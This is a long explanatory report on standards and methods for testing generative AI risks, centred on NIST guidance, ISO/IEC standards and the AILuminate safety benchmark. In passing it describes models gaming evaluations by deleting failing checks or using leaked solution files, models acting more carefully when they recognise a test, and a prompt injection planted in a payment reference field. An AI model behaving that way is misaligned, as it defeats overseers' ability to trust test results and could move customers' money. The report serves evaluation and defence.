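# Standards for Testing and Controlling the Risks of Generative AI

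## What is different about the risks of generative AI, and what a standard does

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. It uses a model, which is a network that a developer has trained on very large amounts of existing material. Most people use a model through an application, a product that adds instructions, data sources, filters and tools. An application that lets the model act, by browsing, sending messages or running code, is an agent. These systems can state falsehoods, leak private data, help someone do harm or follow a stranger's hidden instructions. Companies and governments test for such failures and use controls, which are technical or organisational measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. A standard is a published, agreed description of how to do or judge something. Many of the standards that a careful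 buyer of generative AI would want exist only as drafts, and some do not exist at all.

### Why an ordinary software test falls short

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fees, cards and loans. The bank already knows how to test software such as the program that computes overdraft fees. A tester picks some inputs, works out the right fee for each, runs the program and compares the results. The inputs fall into a few classes (balance above zero, below zero, exactly zero), so one or two cases from each class can represent the rest. A program that passes these tests will keep passing them unless somebody changes it.

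Very little of this works for the chatbot. Customers can type anything and the reply can be any text at all, so nobody can write down the right output in advance, and a person or another program has to judge each reply. The same question can also get different answers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the application usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats. Suppose the chatbot misstates the overdraft fee once in every 1,000 times that customers ask about it. A tester who asks 100 times has a chance of 0.999^100, about 90%, of seeing no error. It takes roughly 3,000 clean runs in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and even then the conclusion holds only for that question in that wording. (Turning off the random draw makes the repeats nearly identical.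 It does nothing for the customer whose phrasing gets the wrong fee every time.)

Wording is probably the harder problem. "Can I get my overdraft fee back?" and "you charged me for nothing" may be the same request, but the model may handle one well and the other badly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives this sensitivity to wording as one reason why results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring, may not hold in real use. NIST makes this point in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually cited as AI 600-1 or the Profile.

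The company that trained the model never tested it on this bank's fee schedule. It could hardly have done so, because customers it has never met also use the model to draft contracts and tutor schoolchildren. NIST warns that success on exams designed for people, including professional licensing exams, does not guarantee reliability in the field concerned. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Passing an exam in financial advice is weak evidence that the model will state the bank's own charges correctly.

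The risks grow once the chatbot can look up transactions. Anyone can send a customer a one-penny payment with a sentence in the reference field, and the model reads that field along with everything else. If the sentence is an instruction and the model follows it as if the customer had given it, that is a prompt injection. It might lead a chatbot that only talks to give the customer false information, or an agent with access to payments to move money. Conventional tests still work for the login page and the account permissions, and the bank should keep running them. For the rest, it also needs red teaming, in which people or programs actively search for ways to make the system fail.

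### The twelve risks in NIST's Profile

NIST published the Profile in July 2024 for voluntary use, after consulting a public working group. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The tests and controls listed here for those risks combine NIST's suggestions with common practice.

| Risk | Plain definition | Main test | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help; expert red teaming | Refusals; filters on requests and replies |
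| Confabulation | False or unsupported content stated as fact, also called hallucination | Comparison of answers with known facts; checks on cited sources | Answers tied to retrieved documents; human review |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, advice on self-harm or crime | Red teaming with disguised requests ("jailbreaks") | Refusals; content filters |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or sensitive inferences about a person from scattered facts | Attempts to extract training data | Removal of personal data and duplicates before training; output filters |
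| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that training and running models consume | Measurement or estimates of energy and water use | Smaller models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse service or stereotyped output for some groups; output that is too uniform | Bias benchmarks; prompts that differ only in the group mentioned | More balanced data; monitoring by group |
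| Human-AI configuration | Too much trust in the system, too little, or emotional attachment to it | User studies and surveys | Notice that the user is talking to a machine; human oversight |
| Information integrity | Cheap production of false or misleading content at scale | Error rates of watermarks and detectors | Provenance data: where content came from and how it changed |
| Information security | Help for hackers; attacks on the AI system itself | Red teaming, scored by attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour) | Narrow permissions; human approval of risky actions |
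| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work; exposure of trade secrets | Prompts that try to draw out protected material | Licensed data; filters for close copies |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery of children; intimate images of adults without their consent | Scans of training data and outputs | Cleaned training data; blocked requests and outputs |
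| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | Supplier checks; fresh tests after changes to a bought-in model | Contracts; an inventory of components |

The risks in the table vary widely in how clearly they can be defined and measured. NIST found no agreed method for estimating environmental impacts. For bias, it is hard even to choose a baseline for deciding when a difference between groups counts as a harm. NIST suggests sorting the risks into three broader categories (malfunction, misuse and effects on society), and data privacy falls into all three, so a single privacy test will not cover it.

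The list also includes only risks that had evidence behind them in mid-2024. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so the list doesn't cover agents that take actions nobody asked for or models that behave differently when they detect a test. Requiring evidence was defensible, but the list has become outdated quickly. The CBRN entry, for example, rests on studies in which models at the time gave minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, and such findings apply only to the models tested.

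NIST has since been filling in individual rows with separate documents, most of them drafts:

- On weapons-related help and similar questions there is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in November. It comes from the government's AI testing centre at NIST, CAISI, which the agency's pages now write CAISSI. (The "SI" is for Super Intelligence, the US administration's current name for AI of every kind.)
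- On security, NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary of attacks and countermeasures with a focus on agents, open for comment until 18 December 2026. An earlier preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, extends NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.
- On privacy, NIST updated its Privacy Framework to take in risks from AI and automated decisions, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details*.

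The Profile's larger weakness is that it suggests more than 200 actions for the twelve risks but seldom gives a way to tell whether an organisation has succeeded. One action is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and use them in deciding whether to release a system, but the Profile does not provide a threshold. Another is to verify the sources that a system cites, without specifying how many to check or what share may be wrong. A third is to red-team for prompt injection, and the bank must guess how many attempts to make, who should make them and for how long. A few actions are more specific. NIST asks for the rates of false positives and false negatives for watermarks and similar marks, and it names particular benchmarks for bias, such as sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. But even for these, the reader must decide what level is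 acceptable.

The lack of pass marks (test results fixed in advance as conditions for release or continued use) is reasonable, because a bank's chatbot and a novelist's writing aid need different limits. But this doesn't justify the lack of shared test methods. If two suppliers each report a 2% attack success rate, the bank can compare the results only if both ran the same sort of attack with the same effort. Tests for dangerous abilities also need a shared method, because a low score may mean only that the testers did little elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.

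### Three kinds of standard

People who ask whether "a standard exists" for some risk often have different things in mind.

A test method specifies which inputs to use, how many times to repeat them, who or what scores the answers, and what to report. It is meant to give comparable results when two competent laboratories test the same chatbot. ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red teaming, is a test method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period ended in October, is one in a looser sense (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This suits the variety of applications, but two banks could both follow the framework and get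 scores that can't be compared.

A control standard sets requirements for the system or its surroundings. One requirement for the chatbot might be that no payment goes out until the customer confirms it outside the chat. An inspector can check whether the confirmation step is there, but finding out whether it stops enough fraud takes a test method. In 2025, the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems.

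A management system standard applies to the organisation. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A bank that adopts it must set an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess the risks and the effects on the people concerned, choose controls and justify the choice against a reference list of 38, audit itself, and correct what it finds. Outside auditors can certify that the bank has such a process and follows it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It does not prove that a product is safe. The bank could hold one and still run a chatbot that misquotes fees, because the standard sets no limit on chatbot errors. The standard is still useful, because a test result does little good if nobody in the organisation has the job of acting on it.

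### From approved work item to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards together in a committee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, and it develops each standard in stages set out in a rulebook that ISO and IEC share.

1. Somebody proposes a new document. If two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and four or five of them promise experts, it becomes an approved work item. At this point there may be little more than a title and an outline.
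2. The experts write working drafts.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft. The committee can skip this stage.
4. A draft international standard goes to a 12-week ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote say yes and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. A final draft gets an eight-week vote, unless the previous ballot left no technical changes to make, and then ISO and IEC publish.

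A standard usually takes 18 to 36 months to go from approval to publication, and is then reviewed at least every five years. Fields that are still changing can use a technical specification, a lighter document that requires less agreement. A standard described as "in development" may be only an approved work item, which gives a tester almost nothing to follow, or it may be a draft international standard, which is usually close to the published text.

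Three years is also a long time in this field, and a method designed for chatbots may be published after the market has moved to agents. It is probably sensible to standardise the procedure and let the test items change. Joint trials, such as those of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, help to show which procedures work on real systems. The network is a group of government institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

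NIST instead publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and issues a final version on its own authority. This is quicker, but other countries do not vote on the final version.

### How voluntary standards come to bind

Nobody has to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or the Profile merely because they exist. The force comes from elsewhere.

Some laws give companies a legal benefit for following a standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. In the European Union, a provider of a high-risk system that follows an officially cited European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act.

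Courts may give weight to a standard even where no statute mentions it. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in 2024, suggests that companies which adopt the Profile's practices may be able to cite them in defence against claims of negligence, bias or infringement. (Its count of over 400 actions in the Profile fits the April 2024 draft better than the final text.) The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks regulators could come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a yardstick. Both firms sell compliance advice, and a bank should not treat their predictions as settled law.

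Banks face more immediate supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in customer service (OCC, 2026). The framework has separate parts on testing, vendor risk and human oversight, so a bank will find it hard to justify not testing its chatbot.

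Companies can use contracts to make a voluntary standard binding on their suppliers. The actions in NIST's Profile include writing contracts that set quality and security requirements, adding clauses that let the buyer evaluate a supplier's processes, and requesting notice of serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests writing transparency duties into procurement agreements, since a company that licenses a model may know little about its data or its limits. Once the supplier signs, a breach of the standard is a breach of contract. A large enough buyer can impose a standard on a whole market by requiring bidders to be certified.

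### The revision of NIST's framework

The Profile is a companion to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is also voluntary but covers AI of all kinds. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the setting and what could go wrong in it), Measure (testing and tracking), and Manage (deciding what to do and doing it). Every action in the Profile has a code based on this scheme. The action about minimum thresholds is GV-1.3-002, the second action under part 1.3 of Govern.

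In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction applied only to the framework, but three of the Profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover much the same subjects.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the announcement has the same four functions. Version 1.0 remains the final text for now, and the Profile is still based on it. If the finished version 2.0 drops or renumbers the parts under those functions, the codes in the Profile will no longer match, and NIST will have a strong reason to revise the Profile. If it does, companies that rely on the Texas defence would have to follow the revised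 Profile.

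## Automated benchmark tests and what their scores prove

In an automated benchmark test, software sends a fixed set of prompts to a model, collects the replies and grades them. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so outside testers often run them first. How much the score proves depends on many choices that the score does not show.

Two documents set out how to make those choices. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, is for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. NIST's accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the practices into three parts: setting objectives and picking benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft and is for outside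 testers who use benchmarks that others built.

AILuminate is a useful benchmark to follow through the steps. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, built it to send a chat model prompts in 12 hazard categories and count the replies that break a written standard. The two documents don't fit it perfectly. The Network mainly covers tests of capability (what a model can do) and leaves out tests of refusals and of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). That excludes AILuminate, which measures whether a model gives harmful replies. NIST's draft also concentrates on capabilities, although the agency notes that many of the practices apply to other properties. A buyer who wants to know about safety therefore has to use guidance written mainly for capability tests. Most of it still applies, and the main exception is the guidance on elicitation.

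### Deciding what to measure

The tester starts by writing down the reason for the test. The bank with the chatbot, which now has to choose between two models, can test which one gives harmful replies less often, but no result can settle a question as vague as whether a model is safe.

The next step is to define exactly what the test measures. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* limits its claim to English text conversations with a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who is malicious or vulnerable. It names twelve hazards. Five are physical: child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crimes. Five are non-physical: defamation, hate, intellectual property, non-violent crimes and privacy. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context.

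Each category's rule for what counts as a violation matters more than its name. In "specialised advice", which a bank might check first because it covers financial advice, a reply breaks the rule mainly when it gives advice without a disclaimer. A chatbot that misquotes the overdraft fee but adds "please check with a qualified adviser" would probably pass.

Then the tester picks the test items. The International Network recommends surveying existing benchmarks and recording what each one claims to measure and whether that claim is justified. Testers should read some of the items. They should also check that the items are neither too easy nor too hard for the models they want to compare, that there are enough of them, and that the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. AILuminate does well on quantity, with over 24,000 prompts per language. Of these, 12,000 are public for practice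 and 12,000 are hidden for the official test.

### Running the test

Before the main run, the tester fixes the protocol, which covers how prompts go in and how replies come out. The Network says that grading should be identical for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. A prompt format that suits one model may make another perform much worse.

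Some settings are easy to overlook. Two companies can serve the same model with different abilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. Filters matter even more. In MLCommons' English results, Mistral Large 24.11 got "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output. A grade therefore applies only to the configuration tested, so the bank should look for the grade of the configuration it plans to use.

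Elicitation comes next. The tester tries different instructions and settings to bring out the model's full ability, and here it is easy to cheat by accident. A tester who tries 20 prompt formats and reports the best score has partly picked the format that got lucky on those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and its remedy is to split the items into separate sets:

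- two to five items for looking around by hand
- roughly 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at until the tuning is over

The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they make the final score imprecise. Reserving a quarter of a 200-question benchmark for the final score leaves 50 questions, so a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

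Capability testers rewrite their prompts to get fewer refusals, because a refusal hides a model's ability. In the safety benchmark AILuminate, by contrast, a refusal is normally a pass, and rewriting the prompts to get around it counts as an attack on the model. MLCommons keeps such attacks in a separate benchmark, which is still a draft. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly every system's score dropped under these scripted attacks, some by a full grade or more. People who improvise their attacks may find weaknesses that a fixed list would miss.

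When a question has one right answer, a short program can grade the reply. Otherwise, another language model usually grades it using a written scoring guide. AILuminate uses a private group of specially tuned models. A developer with access to them could run every reply through them before release and block any they flagged. The product would then get a perfect score without being any safer in the cases the graders miss.

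The Network advises testers to compare an automated judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can distort the test from the start, because people tend to measure whatever a machine can score.

### Debugging and reporting

A bug in a test can produce scores that look valid. For example, if the model's server sometimes fails and returns an empty reply, poorly written grading code would count the reply as safe because it contains nothing harmful. The International Network recommends starting with small runs, reading the transcripts, and comparing early scores with those published by the developer or others. A large gap may mean that the tester's copy of the model is running in a degraded state.

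Models can also get high scores without doing the task. They may search for the answers online, delete the checks they fail or find a solution file left in the test environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites cases that the evaluation organisation METR found in frontier models. These cases show that the problem is real, but not how often it happens. Testers can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and use software to scan the transcripts for cheating.

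The Network tells testers to keep the full logs, model version, provider, code version and every setting for the report, and to put an error range next to each score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes some of this a duty by requiring valid and reproducible evaluations. NIST's draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

MLCommons summarizes its results in five grades. It compares each system with a reference made from the two best-performing models under 15 billion parameters that anyone can download.

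| Grade | Violating replies | Systems in the English results |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all replies | 0 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 4 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 8 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 2 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | 1 |

The four systems graded "Very Good" were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 MoE. The later results in Stanford HAI's report add Phi 4 and a version of Mistral Large with a filter. All these models date from 2024, so their grades provide very little evidence about any system a bank would buy in December 2026. Companies can also opt out. In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, three systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA met the conditions for inclusion but have no grade, because their providers either prohibit benchmarking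 or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

Most of the scale is relative to small models, so a system that hasn't changed can drop a grade if those models improve. A grade of "Good" means about as safe as a good free model, which may not be safe enough for a bank.

### What chance alone can do to a score

Suppose a model gives no harmful reply in 300 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^300. Set that equal to 5% and solve for p, and the answer is just under 1%. So a model that fails one time in 100 still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, and the tester can't rule it out with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is that no failures in n trials leaves room for a true rate of about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

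The rule applies to AILuminate's top grade, which requires a failure rate below 0.1%. As with the overdraft fee, showing this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so the 12,000 hidden prompts are more than enough for the overall grade. But if MLCommons spread them evenly over the 12 categories, each category has 1,000, and zero failures in a category would only rule out rates above 0.3%. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so three hundred rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials.

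A different sort of uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates two things a score might mean: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test's writers might have written. Testers often report the same number for both without saying which one they mean.

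Two imaginary models each score 70% on 200 questions. Model A always gets the same 140 right and the same 60 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 70% with no uncertainty, since another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about six points either way, because a different set of 200 questions might have contained more or fewer of the kind it gets wrong. Running the same test ten times doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Model B has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. One run leaves about six points of uncertainty either way on both measures, and ten runs cut it to about two.

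The bank can find out which questions Model A fails and send those to a person, but it can't do that with Model B.

The statistical model behind 800-3 is easiest to understand in its simplest form:

logit P(correct) = model ability − item difficulty

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on a question of difficulty 3. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the models' answers. The analyst also treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population of questions, which makes it possible to draw conclusions about questions that aren't on the test. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model, and other fields have long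 used it.

Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, gives the main findings:

- The usual formula for the margin of error is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times gives a narrower margin, and the mixed model gives a narrower one still. The scores themselves hardly change.
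- Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on questions like them. A ranking can be correct for the test and still say nothing reliable about the subject.
- On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that the question writers gave had little to do with which questions the models found hard.
- The models scored about 83% both on a set of word problems about small tables and on a set of logic puzzles. On the table problems they tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, as Model A does. On the logic puzzles they were less consistent.

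In its simple form, the method gets its extra precision by assuming that one number captures a model's ability and that a question hard for one model is hard for all of them. A model that is unusually weak in chemistry breaks that assumption. The method includes some checks for this, and a tester should use them before trusting the narrower margins of error.

NIST's researchers worked mainly on how to measure accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy isn't enough. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models, mostly with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft lets testers weigh the number of runs against cost. The researchers say that their findings are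 preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks, but the comparison of Models A and B is enough to justify repeated runs without them.

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the grades are right. Suppose the automatic grader flags 5% of a model's replies as violations. Human checks show that it catches 90% of the real violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of the acceptable replies (its specificity). The true rate is then

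(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87

or about 2.3%, less than half of what the grader reported.

Out of 1,000 replies, about 23 are real violations, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 977 acceptable replies, or about 29, so 29 of its 50 flags are false alarms. When violations are rare, even a small error rate on acceptable replies can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

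The correction depends on the accuracy of the two figures that go into it. If the grader's specificity is really 96%, the corrected rate drops to 1.2%, and at 98% it rises to 3.4%. People would have to check about 1,100 acceptable replies to estimate specificity to within one percentage point, but that is far less work than grading the whole test by hand.

False alarms also narrow the gaps between models' relative grades. Suppose the reference model's true violation rate is 2% and another model's is 0.8%. The second model's rate is less than half the reference's, so it should get "Very Good". The grader from the example would report 4.7% and 3.7%, a ratio of 0.78, which would lower the model's grade to "Good". No model could earn "Excellent" from that grader, since even a perfect model would appear to fail 3% of the time. MLCommons names grader error as one source of the "substantial uncertainty"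 in its results.

The International Network's suggested remedies include using several judges, measuring how often they agree, and a technique called prediction-powered inference. In the basic version of this last technique, people grade a random sample of the replies. The tester subtracts the human average on that sample from the machine's average on the same sample, then subtracts the result from the machine's average on the full set. This avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

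A grader also has to stay the same. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil-rights group, used a commercial model as judge in a test of housing recommendations. It calls the risk that the provider will withdraw the model a significant operational challenge. A new judge has different error rates, so people need to check its grading before anyone compares new scores with old ones.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

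Good statistics can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. NFHA wanted to know whether language models steer home buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods on the basis of race, but its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this. NFHA also found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure. When its staff checked the raw data by hand, they found made-up content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

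Seventeen other civil-rights and civil-society groups signed the letter. They object that somebody could follow the 800-2 draft carefully and still miss discrimination altogether. Their main requests to NIST are:

- objectives that include disparate treatment (different output for the same request, depending on the group) and disparate impact (unequal results across groups), for systems used in high-stakes fields such as housing and lending
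- a written record of whether a chosen benchmark can detect such differences
- new public benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, education, healthcare and employment
- monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm

NIST had announced in January that it did not plan to publish the comments it received. The testing centre's news list for December 2026 includes neither a reply to the letter nor a final version of 800-2. The political climate was also unfavourable to the groups, since the White House had already told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework.

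Some of the requests go beyond what a voluntary guide to test methods can do. For example, NIST cannot make a lender test for disparate impact by putting it in 800-2. But a written record, which was also requested, would fit easily into the draft's existing advice on choosing benchmarks, and would have warned NFHA's testers early on. It would also help the bank, because none of AILuminate's 12 categories compares how a model treats different groups of customers. MLCommons leaves bias out of this version because it believes that testing for bias requires longer conversations.

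Poor construct validity can be remedied by comparing scores with something outside the test. A bank could collect a few hundred real customer questions, have its staff grade each model's replies, and see whether the model with the better benchmark score also gets better grades from staff. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft is meant to help organisations build such tests. MLCommons itself describes AILuminate as having only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad grade is a reason to worry but a good one shows only that the test found no critical weakness.

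### Test questions that leak into training

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well by remembering the answers. This can happen without the developer intending it, because benchmark authors often publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, and training data comes largely from the public internet. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found this creates a gap between benchmark scores and real ability.

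A safety benchmark has no answers to memorise, but a developer can train a model to refuse the benchmark's particular prompts. The model's score then overstates how safely it responds when a customer words the same request differently.

Keeping the questions secret, as MLCommons does with its 12,000 hidden prompts, is less effective when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because every hidden prompt has to pass through them. The developer could keep a copy unless a contract or technical measure prevents it.

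NIST began a more thorough approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. According to the road map from NIST (2026), developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on blind data in a sequestered environment, using the same data, metrics and scoring for every model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial image-analysis tasks, one each in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add natural language processing later, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so AITE does not yet have a test for a bank's chatbot. If NIST extends AITE to text, a set of safety prompts would be a natural addition, because those prompts quickly lose their value once they are public.

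### Scores that bunch at the top

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 showed high or very high saturation. Saturation was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks, with a rate of 42.9% for those less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old.

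Safety tests have the same problem. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of five safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI suggests that such tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences between models.

The usual remedy is to write harder questions, which works for capability tests until the next generation of models arrives. For safety tests, it is less clear what "harder" should mean, because recognizing a well-hidden danger and resisting a user's attempt to trick the model are different abilities. It may be better to change what the score counts. If two models both pass 98% of the time, the bank should look at the remaining 2%, where one model may be giving mildly rude answers and the other instructions for fraud. The Princeton University researchers similarly argue for reporting how severe the failures are,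 along with the worst ones.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. If a model is more careful in those cases, its score will look better than its behaviour with customers. The International Network lists this as a threat to validity. It says testers should search the transcripts for places where the model writes that it may be in a test, report any they find with the scores, and discuss what they might mean.

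This catches only models that write that they are being tested. The Network acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that how to measure this is an open research question. The experimental evidence is also hard to generalise. Researchers have compared how models behave in monitored and unmonitored conditions, but Ulurmak and Kurban stress that those experiments used controlled prompts and gave the models particular training information. The experiments don't show how inaccurate a typical benchmark score is.

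AILuminate's prompts probably differ quite a lot from real requests for harmful help. They are artificial, deliberately clear-cut and easy to grade, and each is given with no conversation before it. People who want help with something harmful are often vague and tend to build up to the request gradually. More realistic prompts are the best remedy available, but they are harder to grade, so testers who use them will usually have to accept more grader error.

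### Rating the benchmarks themselves

A buyer can't check every benchmark for all of these problems. McGregor and colleagues tried to do this for buyers with BenchRisk, a scoring system for benchmarks. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and 196 measures that reduce the risk.

Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for measures that reduce either one. For example, the problem that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, and the raters judged that doing so cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk, which is severity times likelihood, falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. The totals in five areas are then scaled from 0 to 100.

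AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, followed by a private version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI with 61. GPQA, whose hardest questions NIST used in its study, scored 43. Scores differed most on longevity, or how well a benchmark holds up over time. AILuminate got 75 and GPQA got 5, mainly because most academic authors publish their questions. AILuminate was weak on comprehensiveness, at 51. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguards against defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover.

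There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these scores. A BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. The severities and reductions are expert guesses, and when five BenchRisk authors separately rated the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. In future, benchmark authors will rate their own benchmarks without being asked for evidence. Most importantly, the score counts precautions, and nobody has shown that people who rely on a high-scoring benchmark make fewer mistakes. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist, and a bank could learn a lot from its list of 57 problems without looking at the scores.

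### What is agreed, what is a draft and what is missing

The ten members of the International Network, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, agree on the basic procedure for automated capability tests. Under this procedure, testers define the target first, keep the final questions separate from those used for tuning, check automatic graders against human judgments, save the logs and report the uncertainty. This agreement is not fully independent of NIST, which hosted the December 2025 meeting where the preliminary consensus took shape and says that the consensus reflects much of its 800-2 draft (NIST, 2026).

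No government or standards body has yet published a finished method for benchmarks of harmful replies. NIST AI 800-3 is final, but it is a research report on statistics and sets no requirements. NIST AI 800-2 is still a draft. Two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, have reached the publication stage and cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. A third, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will cover what makes a good benchmark and is still in preparation. MLCommons is helping to write it, which makes sense given its experience but also gives the consortium influence over the criteria for judging its own product.

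The biggest gap is in evidence that the scores mean what people take them to mean. Several studies would help, and none of them needs new technology:

- **Scores against real use.** Take ten or more models with different AILuminate grades and have people grade a random sample of their real conversations, with privacy protections. If the order comes out roughly the same, the grades are worth something to a buyer.
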